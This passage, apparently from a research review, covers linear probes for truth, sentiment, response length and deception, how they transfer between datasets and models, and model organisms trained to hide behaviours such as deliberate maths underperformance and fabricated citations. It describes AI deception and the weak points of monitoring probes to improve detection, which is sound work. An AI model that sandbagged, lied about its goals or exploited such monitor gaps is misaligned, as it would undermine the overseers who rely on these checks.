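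The two studies are compatible because Sturgeon and colleagues measured how far a role shifts a probe's score for a falsehood, and a small shift in one probe doesn't guarantee that other probes will rank true answers above false ones. The eight probes differed mainly in their training data, some of which consisted of honest and dishonest answers that followed different instructions. A probe trained on such data can learn to detect compliance as easily as truth. A similar problem may explain why probes failed on the expectation-inverted lies of Ying and colleagues, in which the user had asked for falsehoods.

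### Whose goal a probe would read

A goal probe may likewise read someone else's goal instead of the model's. Suppose an assistant drafts a letter for a passenger who wants a refund from an airline. Its activations may represent the passenger's aim of getting the money, the airline's aim of keeping it, and the assistant's own aim. If the assistant helps the passenger in every training example, a probe for "wants the refund" can learn the passenger's aim as easily as the assistant's.

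Borrowing from the quirky-model experiments, a researcher could test whose goal the probe reads by giving the same complaint to an assistant that works for the airline. If the probe still detects the goal of getting the refund, it is reading a goal described in the text rather than the assistant's own. Training a system to hide its goal would separate the goal it states from the one it pursues, but that alone wouldn't rule out that the probe is reading the user's goal.

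The argument of Farquhar and colleagues would apply to searching for goals without labels. One could look for a direction that represents consistent preferences, where preferring A to B and B to C means also preferring A to C. But a competent villain in a story has consistent preferences too, and a model that writes his lines well probably has to represent them, so the search could find the villain's goals instead of the model's.

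Von Klinski and colleagues could settle whose beliefs count by choosing the default assistant's. Making the same choice for goals is riskier, because a character's goal may guide what the system does. When a model plays a villain, the villain's goal shapes what the model writes, but a different goal may determine whether it stops when the user asks. A probe that reads the villain's goal could predict the next line correctly and still be wrong about whether the model will stop. But if the model can send emails or run code while in character, the villain's goal may be the one a developer most needs to detect.

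## Probes for sentiment and for remaining output length

The transfer failures could be specific to truth, which is hard to separate from common opinion and from the answer a model is about to give. Probes for sentiment and remaining output length help to test this. Sentiment is whether the text a model reads is positive or negative about something. Remaining output length is the number of tokens the model will still write before it stops. It is more like a goal than sentiment is, because it describes the model's own future behaviour.

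### Five ways to find a sentiment direction

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, studied GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. They wrote film reviews from a template, such as "I thought this movie was horrible, I hated it", and recorded the activation at the adjective. They then found a direction in five ways:

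- Difference of means and logistic regression use the labels.
- K-means, which splits the activations into two clusters and joins their centres, and principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction of greatest variation, use no labels.
- Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for the direction that most changes the model's verdict when its value is copied from one review into another.

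In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the cosines between these directions ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, while a random direction had a cosine of at most 0.02 with any of them. Tigges and colleagues conclude that all five approximate the same direction. However, all five methods used the same few dozen adjectives, so the directions could also share peculiarities of that list. The low cosines between truth directions came from probes trained on different datasets, which is a harder test.

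Tigges and colleagues tested the directions on ordinary web text against GPT-4's labels of tokens as positive, negative or neutral. For the 0.1% of tokens with the highest scores and the 0.1% with the lowest, the directions matched GPT-4's labels 78% to 89% of the time. This is good transfer from a template about films, though the result covers only the most extreme scores.

### Negation, adverbs and real reviews

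Negation affects sentiment directions much as it affects truth directions. In "Don't doubt it", the word "doubt" scores as negative in the first layers of GPT-2 small and as positive a few layers later. Across 27 such examples, the score changed sign between the first and tenth layers in 78% to 100% of cases, depending on the method. A probe therefore measures the sentiment of the word in early layers and of the whole phrase in later ones. Poulis and colleagues found a similar change for truth between early and middle layers.

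The direction transferred less reliably when the part of speech changed. Tigges and colleagues tested the k-means direction on sentences in which an adverb describes a traveller's walk as cheerful or gloomy. In GPT-2 medium, accuracy reached 94.7% at layer 11 but was 50% or lower at every layer through layer 5. Layers 5 and 11 both scored 100% on new adjectives and on verbs such as "loved" and "hated", so those results gave no indication of which layer would work for adverbs.

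The sentiment directions also worked less well on real reviews than on template reviews. Tigges and colleagues used the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of one-sentence film reviews. They took pairs of reviews with opposite sentiment, copied the value along the direction from one review to the other, and counted how often the model's prediction flipped. The table shows each method's result at its best layer in a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters.

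| Method | Verdicts flipped, template reviews | Verdicts flipped, real reviews |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 100% | 53.5% |
| Logistic regression | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| Difference of means | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| K-means | 72.7% | 14.8% |
| PCA | 72.7% | 12.3% |
| Random direction | 0% | 0.6% |

Most methods lost about four fifths of their effect. Part of the loss may come from the test itself, because the emotional words are always in the same position in two template reviews but rarely are in two real ones.

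### Removing the sentiment direction

Tigges and colleagues also removed the DAS direction from the activations of the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. They kept only SST reviews that contained a comma and that the model classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%, and chance was 50%. Removing the direction at every token and layer lowered accuracy to 62%, a loss of 76% of the accuracy above chance. Removing it only at the commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, or 36% of the accuracy above chance. Removing random directions changed the results by less than 1%.

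A comma has no sentiment of its own, so the model must use it to store the sentiment of the words before it. Marks and Tegmark's choice to read truth from the full stop fits this pattern. In short stories about people who love or hate parties, the stored summary also mattered more when more irrelevant text followed each phrase. Changing the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of changing the phrases before them when the stories contained no irrelevant text, but 1.15 times when 22 irrelevant tokens followed each phrase. The best token for a probe to read may therefore depend on how much text comes afterwards.

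### From emotions to sentiment

Two later studies start from emotions instead of sentiment labels. Radwan (2026), in *Nine Emotion Centroids*, collected about 50 short passages for each of eight emotions and a neutral category, averaged the activations in each category, and took the direction along which the nine averages differ most. On SST-2, a two-label version of the film reviews, this direction had an AUROC of 0.772 in Llama 3 8B, compared with 0.828 for a probe trained on 6,920 labelled reviews. Replacing the passages with the nine category names reduced the AUROC to 0.50, so the method needs varied text.

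*Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (Khan, Bin Ather and colleagues, 2026) uses eight emotion vectors, each the mean activation for one emotion minus the average of the means for the other seven. Khan and colleagues scored texts along all eight vectors in two Qwen2.5 models, then trained a logistic regression to predict sentiment labels from the scores. This is only partly a test of transfer, because the regression learned its weights from sentiment labels, even though the vectors came from emotion data.

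| Model | Dataset | Emotion scores | Full activation | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | SST-2 | 81.9% | 89.1% | 63.1% |
| 3 billion parameters | SST-2 | 79.1% | 91.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.5 billion parameters | TweetEval (tweets) | 88.7% | 91.7% | 53.1% |
| 3 billion parameters | TweetEval (tweets) | 90.7% | 93.5% | 54.2% |

The emotion scores contain most of the sentiment information in tweets but noticeably less of it in film reviews. Between 41% and 59% of the squared length of the sentiment direction lies in the space that the emotion vectors span, compared with about 1% or less for random spaces of the same size. Emotion and sentiment are therefore closely related in these models, but the overlap doesn't show that a model recognises an emotion first and infers the sentiment from it, because a word like "wonderful" could easily move the activations along both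 the emotion and sentiment directions.

Khan and colleagues also combined the emotions into a single direction by subtracting the negative ones from the positive ones. Its cosine with the sentiment direction was only 0.04 to 0.23. Removing one pattern common in neutral text raised the cosine to between 0.55 and 0.72, yet the emotion probes became slightly less accurate in all four cases. A probe with eight scores can probably weight them so that the shared pattern cancels, which would explain why removing it beforehand didn't help. As in the work of Ying and colleagues on truth, the ordinary cosine is a poor predictor of how well a probe can perform.

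Removing the emotion space at one layer lowered accuracy on tweets by more than 9 percentage points in both models, while removing random spaces of the same dimension lowered it by less than 1 point. But the emotion space contains much more of the activation than a random space does, so removing it disturbs the activation more. When Khan and colleagues made the disturbances equal, removing the emotion space lowered accuracy by only 2.4 points more than removing a random one in the smaller model, and 1.1 points more in the larger. Whether the difference in the larger model is significant depends on the method of correcting for multiple comparisons, and none of the differences on SST-2 were significant after correction.

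This weakens other comparisons with random directions. Radwan found that removing the emotion-based direction lowered three models' scores by 5.5 to 37.2 points, compared with less than 1 point for random directions of the same length. But directions of the same length can disturb a model by different amounts, and this also applies to the random directions that Tigges and colleagues removed. However, both studies removed their directions at every layer, which gives the model less chance to rebuild the information, so the smaller effects in Khan and colleagues' study don't refute their findings.

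In a stricter transfer test, Khan and colleagues trained classifiers that combine the emotion scores with the model's own preference for "positive" or "negative", then applied them unchanged to 20,000 Amazon reviews. In the smaller model, the emotion scores added 6.3 points of accuracy on tweets but only 0.5 on Amazon reviews. In the larger model, they added 1.6 points on tweets but lowered accuracy on the reviews by 0.3.

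### Predicting how much a model will still write

Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, trained linear probes to predict a number rather than a class. If a response has T tokens, the probe should output

r_t = T − t

after token t, so the right answer after the 50th token of a 200-token response is 150. They used three instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and measured how many tokens the predictions were off by on average. The baseline always guesses the median remaining length in the test dataset. This is a demanding comparison, because the baseline uses the test data's own lengths and the probe does not.

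On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the probe for Llama 3.1 8B was off by 37 tokens on average and the baseline by 70. The probe beat the baseline in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. In 13 of them, it was also more accurate, by more than a token, than estimating the total length from the prompt and counting down. The activations in the middle of a response therefore often contain updated information about the remaining length.

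Some of that information comes from the wording of the prompt. For total length on GSM8K, a regression on only the prompt's length and vocabulary achieved half of the probe's improvement over the baseline. This regression serves the same purpose as Garg's floors for truth probes.

It is also unclear how much of the signal is about future output. *LARFT* (2026), a study of how models follow length instructions, distinguishes planned length from the length written so far. Probes can read planned length at the first generated token from around layer 10, and the length written so far from layer 2. A probe for remaining length may combine the two, though only planned length is about future output. Merzouk and colleagues found that their probe's estimate of remaining length rose by 73 tokens on average when a Qwen model wrote "Wait", usually a sign that it was about to reconsider. The model's own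 estimate may have changed, or the probe may just be responding to the word itself.

Linear probes can't necessarily predict the content of the remaining output just because they can predict its length. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that in general text, linear probes for the token eight places ahead do no better than guessing from word frequencies.

### Why natural data transfers better than synthetic data

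Merzouk and colleagues trained probes for remaining output length on one dataset and tested them on the others. Two of the datasets were synthetic, with the model counting up to a number or down from it, and five were natural, with mathematics, exam and trivia questions. Between different natural datasets, probes beat the baseline in 19 of 26 cases. Probes trained on natural data beat it on synthetic data in 10 of 18 cases, but probes trained on synthetic data beat it on natural data in none of 22 cases.

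The table shows the probe's error divided by the baseline's for Llama 3.1 8B, so values below 1 are successes. MMLU-Pro consists of exam questions, and OpenThoughts contains varied problems with long worked solutions.

| Training data | Counting up | Counting down | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro | OpenThoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting up | 0.30 | 0.84 | 1.44 | 1.33 | 1.49 |
| Counting down | 1.56 | 0.04 | 1.25 | 1.37 | 1.48 |
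| GSM8K | 1.11 | 1.27 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 1.06 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| OpenThoughts | 0.85 | 0.86 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

The probe trained on counting down is nearly perfect on its own data but has the worst score in the table on counting up. When a model counts down, the number it has just written nearly determines the remaining length. When it counts up, a small number means that a lot is left, so a probe that relied on the current number would predict that little is left. Merzouk and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but if it is right, the failure is much like that of the "larger than" probes on "smaller than" statements.

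Their own, more general explanation is that one feature of the prompt fixes the length in the synthetic data, so a probe can use any direction that correlates with that feature. Natural responses vary in length for many reasons, so a probe trained on them needs a direction that works across different prompts, and that direction also works on some of the counting tasks.

The number of training examples doesn't explain the difference well. OpenThoughts provided about 500 usable training responses, compared with 301 for each counting task and over 7,000 for GSM8K. Yet in Llama, the OpenThoughts probe transferred to three of the four other datasets, while the GSM8K probe transferred to only one. GSM8K is natural but narrow, so the results favour natural data that is also varied. This agrees with Liu and colleagues' finding that the variety of tasks mattered more than the number of examples for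 truth probes. Training a probe on several datasets together would test the advice directly, but Merzouk and colleagues didn't do this.

The counts also overstate the asymmetry. The ten successes on synthetic data had errors only 2% to 15% below the baseline's. A probe whose predictions were all 200 tokens too high would rank every position correctly but still have a larger error than the baseline, so the 22 failures don't prove that the synthetic probes' directions contain no information about natural text. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (Dong, Zhou et al., 2025) measured correlations instead. Its probes are small neural networks that read the prompt, and their predictions still correlated strongly with response length on a second dataset, although accuracy fell. But this test used only natural prompts.

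### How the two concepts compare with truth

| | Truth | Sentiment | Remaining length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Sharp for simple facts, disputed for lies and role-play | A matter of degree, with many neutral cases | Exact for any response that ends |
| Labels | Require someone who knows the answer | Require human or machine judgement | Come from counting tokens |
| Causal tests | Steering, with mixed results | Removal and copying of directions in several models | Steering in one model on one dataset |

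Probes for remaining output length don't transfer reliably even between counting up and counting down, where the definition is exact and the labels contain no errors. This suggests that vague definitions and mistaken labels don't cause most transfer failures, since length probes should transfer best if they did. Narrow training data is a better explanation because it can affect all three concepts. The studies used different measures and models, so their scores can't be used to rank the concepts by how well their probes transfer.

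Evidence that models use the direction a probe finds is strongest for sentiment and weakest for length. Merzouk and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K at three layers. At layer 24, pushing one way along the probe direction shortened the average response from 227 tokens to 155, and pushing the other way lengthened it to 283. At layer 8, a small push meant to lengthen responses shortened them. They didn't try random directions, so pushes of the same size in other directions might also change the length. They also note that the model may not normally use a direction, even if steering along it controls length, and that testing this would require removing or replacing the model's natural activity along that direction.

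## Moving a probe from one model to another

A probe for Qwen2.5-3B, whose activations have 2,048 entries, can't even compute a score for Llama 3.1 8B, whose activations have 4,096.

A probe can fail to transfer even between models of equal width, because training doesn't fix what each activation entry stands for. Rotating all of a network's activations and adjusting its weights to match would leave its outputs essentially the same. There is therefore no reason to expect two separately trained models to use the same coordinates. If one represents truth along (1, 0) and the other along (0, 1), the first model's probe picks up nothing about truth in the second.

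Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, copied probes between Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which both have 32 layers and activations with 4,096 entries. On multiple-choice trivia, probes averaged an AUROC of 0.97 on their own model and 0.48 when copied to the other. Individual results for copied probes ranged from 0.20 to 0.70, so a copied probe can rank most examples in the wrong order. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.10 between truth scores in two unrelated models, Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B. Rotating one model's coordinates to fit the other's raised the correlation, but not to the level found between models in the same family.

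A probe trained on a base model can work unchanged on later models trained from that model's weights. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) found that the direction separating unsafe from safe requests turned by 17 to 35 degrees in such models, yet the unchanged probe's AUROC fell by at most 0.015.

Another option is to leave the probe on its own model and have that model read text written by other models. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi et al., 2025) did this with hallucination probes, and scores were typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of those on the model's own text. This is useful when the evidence is in the text, but it can't detect anything the writing model represents but doesn't put in the text.

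### Learning a map between two models

Suppose model A has a probe and model B needs one. A researcher runs the same unlabelled text through both models and records pairs of activations, h_A and h_B, from one layer in each. The next step is to fit a matrix M and an offset b that predict A's activations from B's:

h_A ≈ M h_B + b

The researcher can then convert any activation of B into A's coordinates and score it with A's probe direction w:

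w · (M h_B + b) = (Mᵀw) · h_B + w · b

The vector Mᵀw is therefore a probe direction for B. The last term adds the same amount to every score, so it can affect the threshold but not the AUROC.

Moving a probe from model A to model B uses the map from B to A. For example, suppose B's activations are the same as A's except that the second entry is ten times as large, and A's probe is (1, 1). The map from B to A divides the second entry by ten, so the probe for B is (1, 0.1), which gives exactly the original scores. Using the map from A to B would give (1, 10), which weights the second feature 100 times too heavily. A steering direction does need the map from A to B, because it changes an activation rather than scoring it.

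Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, learned such maps from web text. Model stitching originally meant feeding the output of one network's early layers into another's later layers through a simple learned map. Chen and colleagues used it on pairs of models from the same family: Pythia 70M and 160M, GPT-2 small and medium, and Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They trained the maps in both directions together, with a penalty when an activation mapped to the other model and back didn't match the original.

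Chen and colleagues tested probes on eight two-class datasets. In the Pythia pair, a probe trained on the smaller model's activations was about as accurate on the larger model as a probe trained on the larger model's own activations. They also tried probes that read only 1 to 50 features of a sparse autoencoder, which they moved with the same maps. These probes worked reasonably well without retraining on most datasets, but not on those about code and language identification. The GPT-2 pair gave similar results. Retraining the probe on the same features restored its accuracy on code and language identification.

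The features therefore still contained the information, but the old probe's weights or threshold no longer suited them. Chen and colleagues reported accuracy rather than AUROC, so changing the threshold alone might have restored the accuracy.

Their steering results suggest that a map may also lose concepts that its training text rarely contains. They took directions that make the larger Gemma model answer in a particular language and moved them to the smaller one. The moved direction for German produced German answers 79% of the time, compared with 81% for the smaller model's own direction. For Latvian, the figures were 0% and 50%. The maps were trained on web text, and languages that are more common in web text generally transferred better.

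Chen and colleagues did not test transfer between model families. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) fitted maps between Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B on 12,800 neutral Wikipedia texts, then used them to move probes for truthfulness and sentiment. Across the 12 combinations of concept, source and target, the moved probes kept 81% to 91% of the target model's own probes' margin above an AUROC of 0.5. For example, if the target's own probe had an AUROC of 0.97, a moved probe that kept 81% of the margin would score 0.88.

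These percentages overstate how well the probes transferred, because AUROC changes little near its maximum. When Sadeghi and Becker converted the scores into distances between the two classes, the moved probes kept 65% to 79% of the original distance. The maps also explained only 13% to 47% of the variation in activations on the test texts, compared with 48% to 70% on neutral text. A probe can still work with a rough map if the map preserves the one direction the probe needs. Steering directions kept 44% to 93% of their effect and did worse than the corresponding probe in 11 of the 12 combinations.

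Moving a probe also requires choosing which layers to connect. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) proposes learning this choice from the data as well, and reports that a hallucination probe transferred better with learned connections than with fixed layer pairings.

### Describing an activation by its similarities

Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, proposed a method that needs no learned map. The researcher picks a fixed set of inputs, called anchors, and runs them through both models. The researcher then replaces each new activation with a list of its similarities to the anchors' activations in the same model. The list has one entry per anchor, regardless of the model's width.

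In the example below, model A has two-dimensional activations and model B has three-dimensional ones. B uses different coordinates and makes every vector twice as long.

| Input | Activation in A | Activation in B | Cosine with the new statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 0, 2) | 0.60 in both |
| Anchor 2 | (0, 1) | (0, −2, 0) | 0.80 in both |
| Anchor 3 | (4, 3) | (0, −6, 8) | 0.96 in both |
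| New statement | (3, 4) | (0, −8, 6) | |

For the third anchor, the cosine is (4×3 + 3×4)/(5×5) = 0.96 in A and (48 + 48)/(10×10) = 0.96 in B. The statement therefore has the same list of cosines, (0.60, 0.80, 0.96), in both models. If a probe trained on such lists in A has weights (−1, 1, 0), it gives the statement a score of 0.20 in either model.

The match is exact because rotating or uniformly enlarging a set of vectors leaves the angles between them unchanged. Other differences change the angles. For example, if a third model had A's activations with the second entry doubled, the list would be (0.35, 0.94, 0.97) and the score 0.59. Unlike a learned linear map, a list of similarities can't undo this stretch, so the method depends on the two models already arranging their inputs in similar ways.

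Bakker and Louizos applied a version of this method that uses angles instead of cosines. They joined the activations from all layers into one long vector before comparing it with the anchors, which removes the need to match layers between models. For trivia and for detecting unsafe responses, they used six instruction-tuned models with 3 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. For mathematics, they used four models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, including Gemma and OLMo. Each model in turn served as the new model.

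The method also includes a calibration step that chooses which model's probe to move. This step tests each candidate probe on the other models that already have labels and picks the best, so it needs no labels from the new model. The table compares calibrated transfer with probes trained on the new model, and both use anchors.

| What the probe predicts | Own probe, AUROC | Moved probe, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
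| The answer the model will choose, TruthfulQA | 0.998 | 0.983 |
| The correct answer, MMLU | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| The correct answer, TruthfulQA | 0.891 | 0.731 |
| Whether the response is unsafe, BeaverTails | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Whether a solution will be correct, MATH | 0.818 | 0.780 |

Moved probes lost at most 1.5 AUROC points when predicting the model's own choice (first row). This task is the easiest because the probe reads the last token before the model outputs a letter.

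For TruthfulQA's correct answers, most of the drop in performance came from probes moved to Llama 3.2 3B. All of them were near chance, with an average AUROC of 0.46, although the model's own probe worked well. Llama 3.2 3B was also the least accurate model on TruthfulQA, choosing the right one of two answers only 56% of the time. Across all trivia datasets and models, the rank correlation between the accuracy of the model a probe was moved to and how well the probe transferred was 0.98. Transfer was similarly asymmetric between sizes of Llama. A probe moved from a 1-billion-parameter model to a 70-billion-parameter one scored 0.95, while a probe moved in the other direction scored 0.51.

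Bakker and Louizos infer that transfer is less reliable for models that do poorly on the task, much as Bao and colleagues found truth probes less reliable in weaker models. But the moved probes may have been detecting which answer the model was about to choose. The models answered 87% of the two-choice MMLU questions correctly, so such a probe would seem to detect correct answers well in these models but fail on a model that often chooses wrongly. Testing the moved probes only on questions that the new model gets wrong would help distinguish the two explanations.

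Low accuracy may not explain every failure. A probe for correct mathematical solutions scored 0.52 when moved to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, while a probe trained on that model scored 0.79. Trivia probes moved to the same model worked well, so successful transfer on one task doesn't guarantee it on another.

### The *Rift* preprint on lies

Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, makes the bolder claim that models from different families share much of their representation of deception. He told three small models (Qwen2.5-1.5B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Phi-3-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters) to give false answers in a role-play, and compared these with honest answers about the same 24 facts. He then used similarities to 48 anchors to move probes between the models. The moved probes had AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.98, with an average of 0.933. The average was still 0.821 when the lies in the new model came from a bluffing game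 instead.

The lie prompts were longer than the honest ones, so Nyoma added meaningless filler to the honest prompts until the lengths matched. Probes still transferred between Qwen and SmolLM2, scoring 0.87 to 0.90, but in pairings with Phi-3, transfer failed or reversed. The score for the probe moved from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0. Nyoma suggests that Phi-3 is unusually sensitive to the filler and treats the result as unresolved. Whatever the cause, filler can reverse the probe's predictions, so the probe is responding to more than deception.

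A probe trained on lies in English also had an AUROC of 1.000 in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German, and this result did hold under the length control. But the tests in all five languages used the same Qwen model, so this is evidence of transfer between languages, not between models.

A more serious problem is that both the role-play and the bluffing game instruct the model to say something false. A probe that responds to such an instruction could pass all of these tests, including the length control, without detecting whether the answer is a lie. The preprint is therefore weak evidence that two small models represent instructed lying in similar ways, and it gives little reason to expect a probe moved between models to catch lies that nobody requested.

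### Three meanings of "universal"

Claims that a concept is universal across models can mean at least three things, which require different data from a new model.

| Claim | Data needed from the new model |
|---|---|
| A linear probe can read the concept in every model | Labelled examples, to train a new probe |
| The models' directions correspond under a map | Unlabelled text that both models have processed |
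| One fixed set of weights and one threshold work in every model | Unlabelled anchors, to put activations into shared coordinates |

The first claim has by far the strongest evidence, since researchers have trained accurate truth probes on many models. That claim doesn't imply that a moved probe will work, as GPT-OSS and Llama 3.2 3B show. The second claim has good support for truthfulness and sentiment in the three models that Sadeghi and Becker tested. The third can still fail when the second holds, as probably happened with Chen and colleagues' probes for code and language. High AUROCs can't establish the third claim either, because AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold.

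Moving a probe requires no labels from the new model, but checking that it still works does. These labels are easy to get for the truth of simple statements, because "Paris is in France" has the same label for every model, and a researcher could just as easily use them to train a new probe. Labels for a model's own behaviour don't carry over, so someone has to determine again whether each solution is correct or each response is unsafe. For a hidden goal there may be no reliable way to determine the label, so goal probes would depend heavily on transfer between models.

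## Deception probes in new settings and on models with hidden goals

A deception probe could help expose a model's hidden goal even if nobody can label that goal with certainty. If the model lies by denying the goal when asked, the probe could detect the lie without having been trained on examples of that goal. The probe would have to transfer to lies unlike those in its training data, including lies the model tells without a prompt instructing it to.

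### Probes trained on instructions to deceive

*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of transfer in Llama 3.3 70B. Cooney, Africa and Irving, who rebuilt the probe for *Did you lie?* (2026), describe its training data. Each example combines an instruction to be honest or to deceive with a simple factual statement that is cut off five words before its end. The probe is trained on the last five tokens of the fragment, at a single layer. It scores a new response by averaging its output over all the response's tokens. Because the statements are cut off before they are complete, the two classes differ mainly in the instruction, not in whether the text is true.

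The test scenarios were quite different from these fragments. They included role-play, a simulated stock trader who hides that he used inside information, and a model that deliberately does badly on a test. Transfer was very good, with an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.999.

The share of lies that the probe catches at a fixed threshold is less certain. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the probe caught 96% of the lies in the role-play scenarios at a threshold meant to flag 1% of harmless responses. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code had set this threshold from the scores of individual tokens, although the probe judges each response by its average token score. After they corrected this, the probe caught 73.2% of the lies.

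Such an error can arise when responses differ in length. Suppose 95 of 100 harmless responses have 100 tokens each, all scoring 0, and the other five have 10 tokens each, all scoring 4. The high scores belong to 50 of 9,550 tokens, so a threshold just above 0 flags about 0.5% of tokens but 5% of responses. The correction doesn't affect the AUROC. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had noted that the threshold was unstable, and that small changes, such as reading a different layer, could greatly change how many lies the probe caught.

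### Other styles and other kinds of lie

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained linear probes on four sizes of Google's Gemma 3, from 1 to 27 billion parameters. The models answered 1,000 factual questions under an honest prompt and under a prompt asking for false answers. The probes read the last token of each answer and had an AUROC of at least 0.998 at every size. A classifier given only the text of the answers scored between 0.48 and 0.56, so the wording alone barely distinguished the two kinds of answer.

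Even so, the probes may not have been detecting lies. In 29% to 41% of the "deceptive" examples, the model had ignored the prompt and answered correctly. In the two model sizes where Kumar checked, the probe did equally well whether or not the model had lied, with AUROCs of 0.998 or higher in both groups. It was therefore detecting either an intention to deceive or just the deceptive prompt.

Kumar then had the models answer in eight styles, including those of a pirate, a child and Shakespeare. Probes trained on plain answers did much worse on these, and in the largest model they fell to chance. Adding four of the styles to the training data raised the average AUROC on the other four to 0.979 in the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 in the largest, so the largest model's bigger drop had come from the narrow training data. But the honest and deceptive answers still came from different prompts.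 The recovery therefore shows that a probe can learn to ignore style, but doesn't show whether it can distinguish a lie from an instruction to lie.

Probe performance fell more when the kind of deception changed. Kumar used two other datasets, one of role-play that requires deceiving someone and one from MASK, a benchmark in which a model's stated answer contradicts what it seems to believe. The table gives the AUROC of each probe on data it wasn't trained on.

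| Training data | Test data | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | Role-play | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Instructed lies | MASK | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Role-play | Instructed lies | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Role-play | MASK | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| MASK | Instructed lies | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| MASK | Role-play | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

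Reading activations from the layer that best suited the test data didn't help in the two larger models. Kumar concludes that kinds of deception occupy increasingly separate regions as models grow. The table only partly supports this. Transfer from role-play to MASK collapses in the larger models, but transfer from role-play to instructed lies is better in the largest model than in the smallest. Separate regions also wouldn't explain a score of 0.15, which is far below chance. A score that low suggests that the probe picked up a feature that goes with deception in one dataset and with honesty in the other.

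Kumar also rejects the idea that deception has a single direction, partly because a probe limited to the direction along which the activations vary most had an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80. Probes that combined 50 such directions scored at least 0.994. But a linear probe on 50 directions v₁ to v₅₀ still computes one weighted sum, with the probe direction

w = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a₅₀v₅₀

The result shows only that deception doesn't lie along the direction of greatest variation, which is a much weaker claim than that deception has no single general direction. The failures in the table are better evidence for that stronger claim, though narrow training could also explain them.

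More varied training data don't always help, either. Cooney and colleagues collected lies from 31 models under 64 prompts, which pressured the model, gave it a role or told it to lie. They trained the Goldowsky-Dill probe on its original pairs and then on a more varied set. The median score fell slightly with the varied set, from 0.84 to 0.81. The score for Qwen 3.6 27B rose from 0.84 to 0.92, while the score for the closely related Qwen 3.5 27B fell from 0.95 to 0.82.

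These scores are balanced accuracies, the average of the share of lies a detector flags and the share of honest answers it doesn't flag. Random guessing gives 0.5. For these prompted lies, the detectors generally did better on more capable models.

### Training a model to hide something

In all of the examples so far, a prompt led the model to lie. A model with a hidden goal would deny the goal because of its training, and its activations might then differ from those during prompted lies. To study this, researchers build model organisms, which are models trained to have a known trait so that others can test methods for detecting it.

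Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute point out that a model organism may say false things without lying. A model trained to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It might instead have come to believe the claim, or produce the words as a reflex. They reviewed seven families of publicly available organisms and found limited evidence that most of them hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about.

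Llama 3.3 70B, the basis of many of these organisms, seems especially unsuitable. Without special training, it said it made up citations in answer to 8 of 40 questions about that behaviour, while two Qwen models each did so once. If a model describes itself this poorly, it's hard to know whether its denials are lies.

Cooney and colleagues therefore built 13 organisms from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, which both write out a chain of thought, or reasoning, before they answer. They made each one as follows:

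1. They wrote a prompt describing a hidden behaviour and telling the model to think about it openly in its reasoning but deny it in its answers.
2. Another model wrote about 2,000 questions, some meant to trigger the behaviour and some close to its limits. Ordinary trivia questions helped to preserve the model's normal behaviour.
3. The Qwen model answered with the prompt in place, and a third model made small corrections.
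4. They removed the prompt and fine-tuned the Qwen model on the corrected transcripts, so that it behaved as if the prompt were still there.

One model organism makes up citations in answers about AI safety. Another deliberately makes mistakes on maths questions in English but not in other languages. A third assumes that the user is a woman and a fourth that the user is a man, and both deny knowing the user's gender.

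To check that a denial was a lie, Cooney and colleagues kept only answers whose reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief. But the training transcripts included such reasoning, so the organism may only have learned to write it. The researchers therefore also gave some organisms new tasks in which the belief matters but nobody asks about it. For example, translating "I went to the bakery" into French requires choosing between masculine and feminine forms. The gender organisms used the trained gender in 60% of such tasks when built on Qwen 3.5 and 78% when built on Qwen 3.6. The maths organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions.

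### Why the probes did poorly on trained lies

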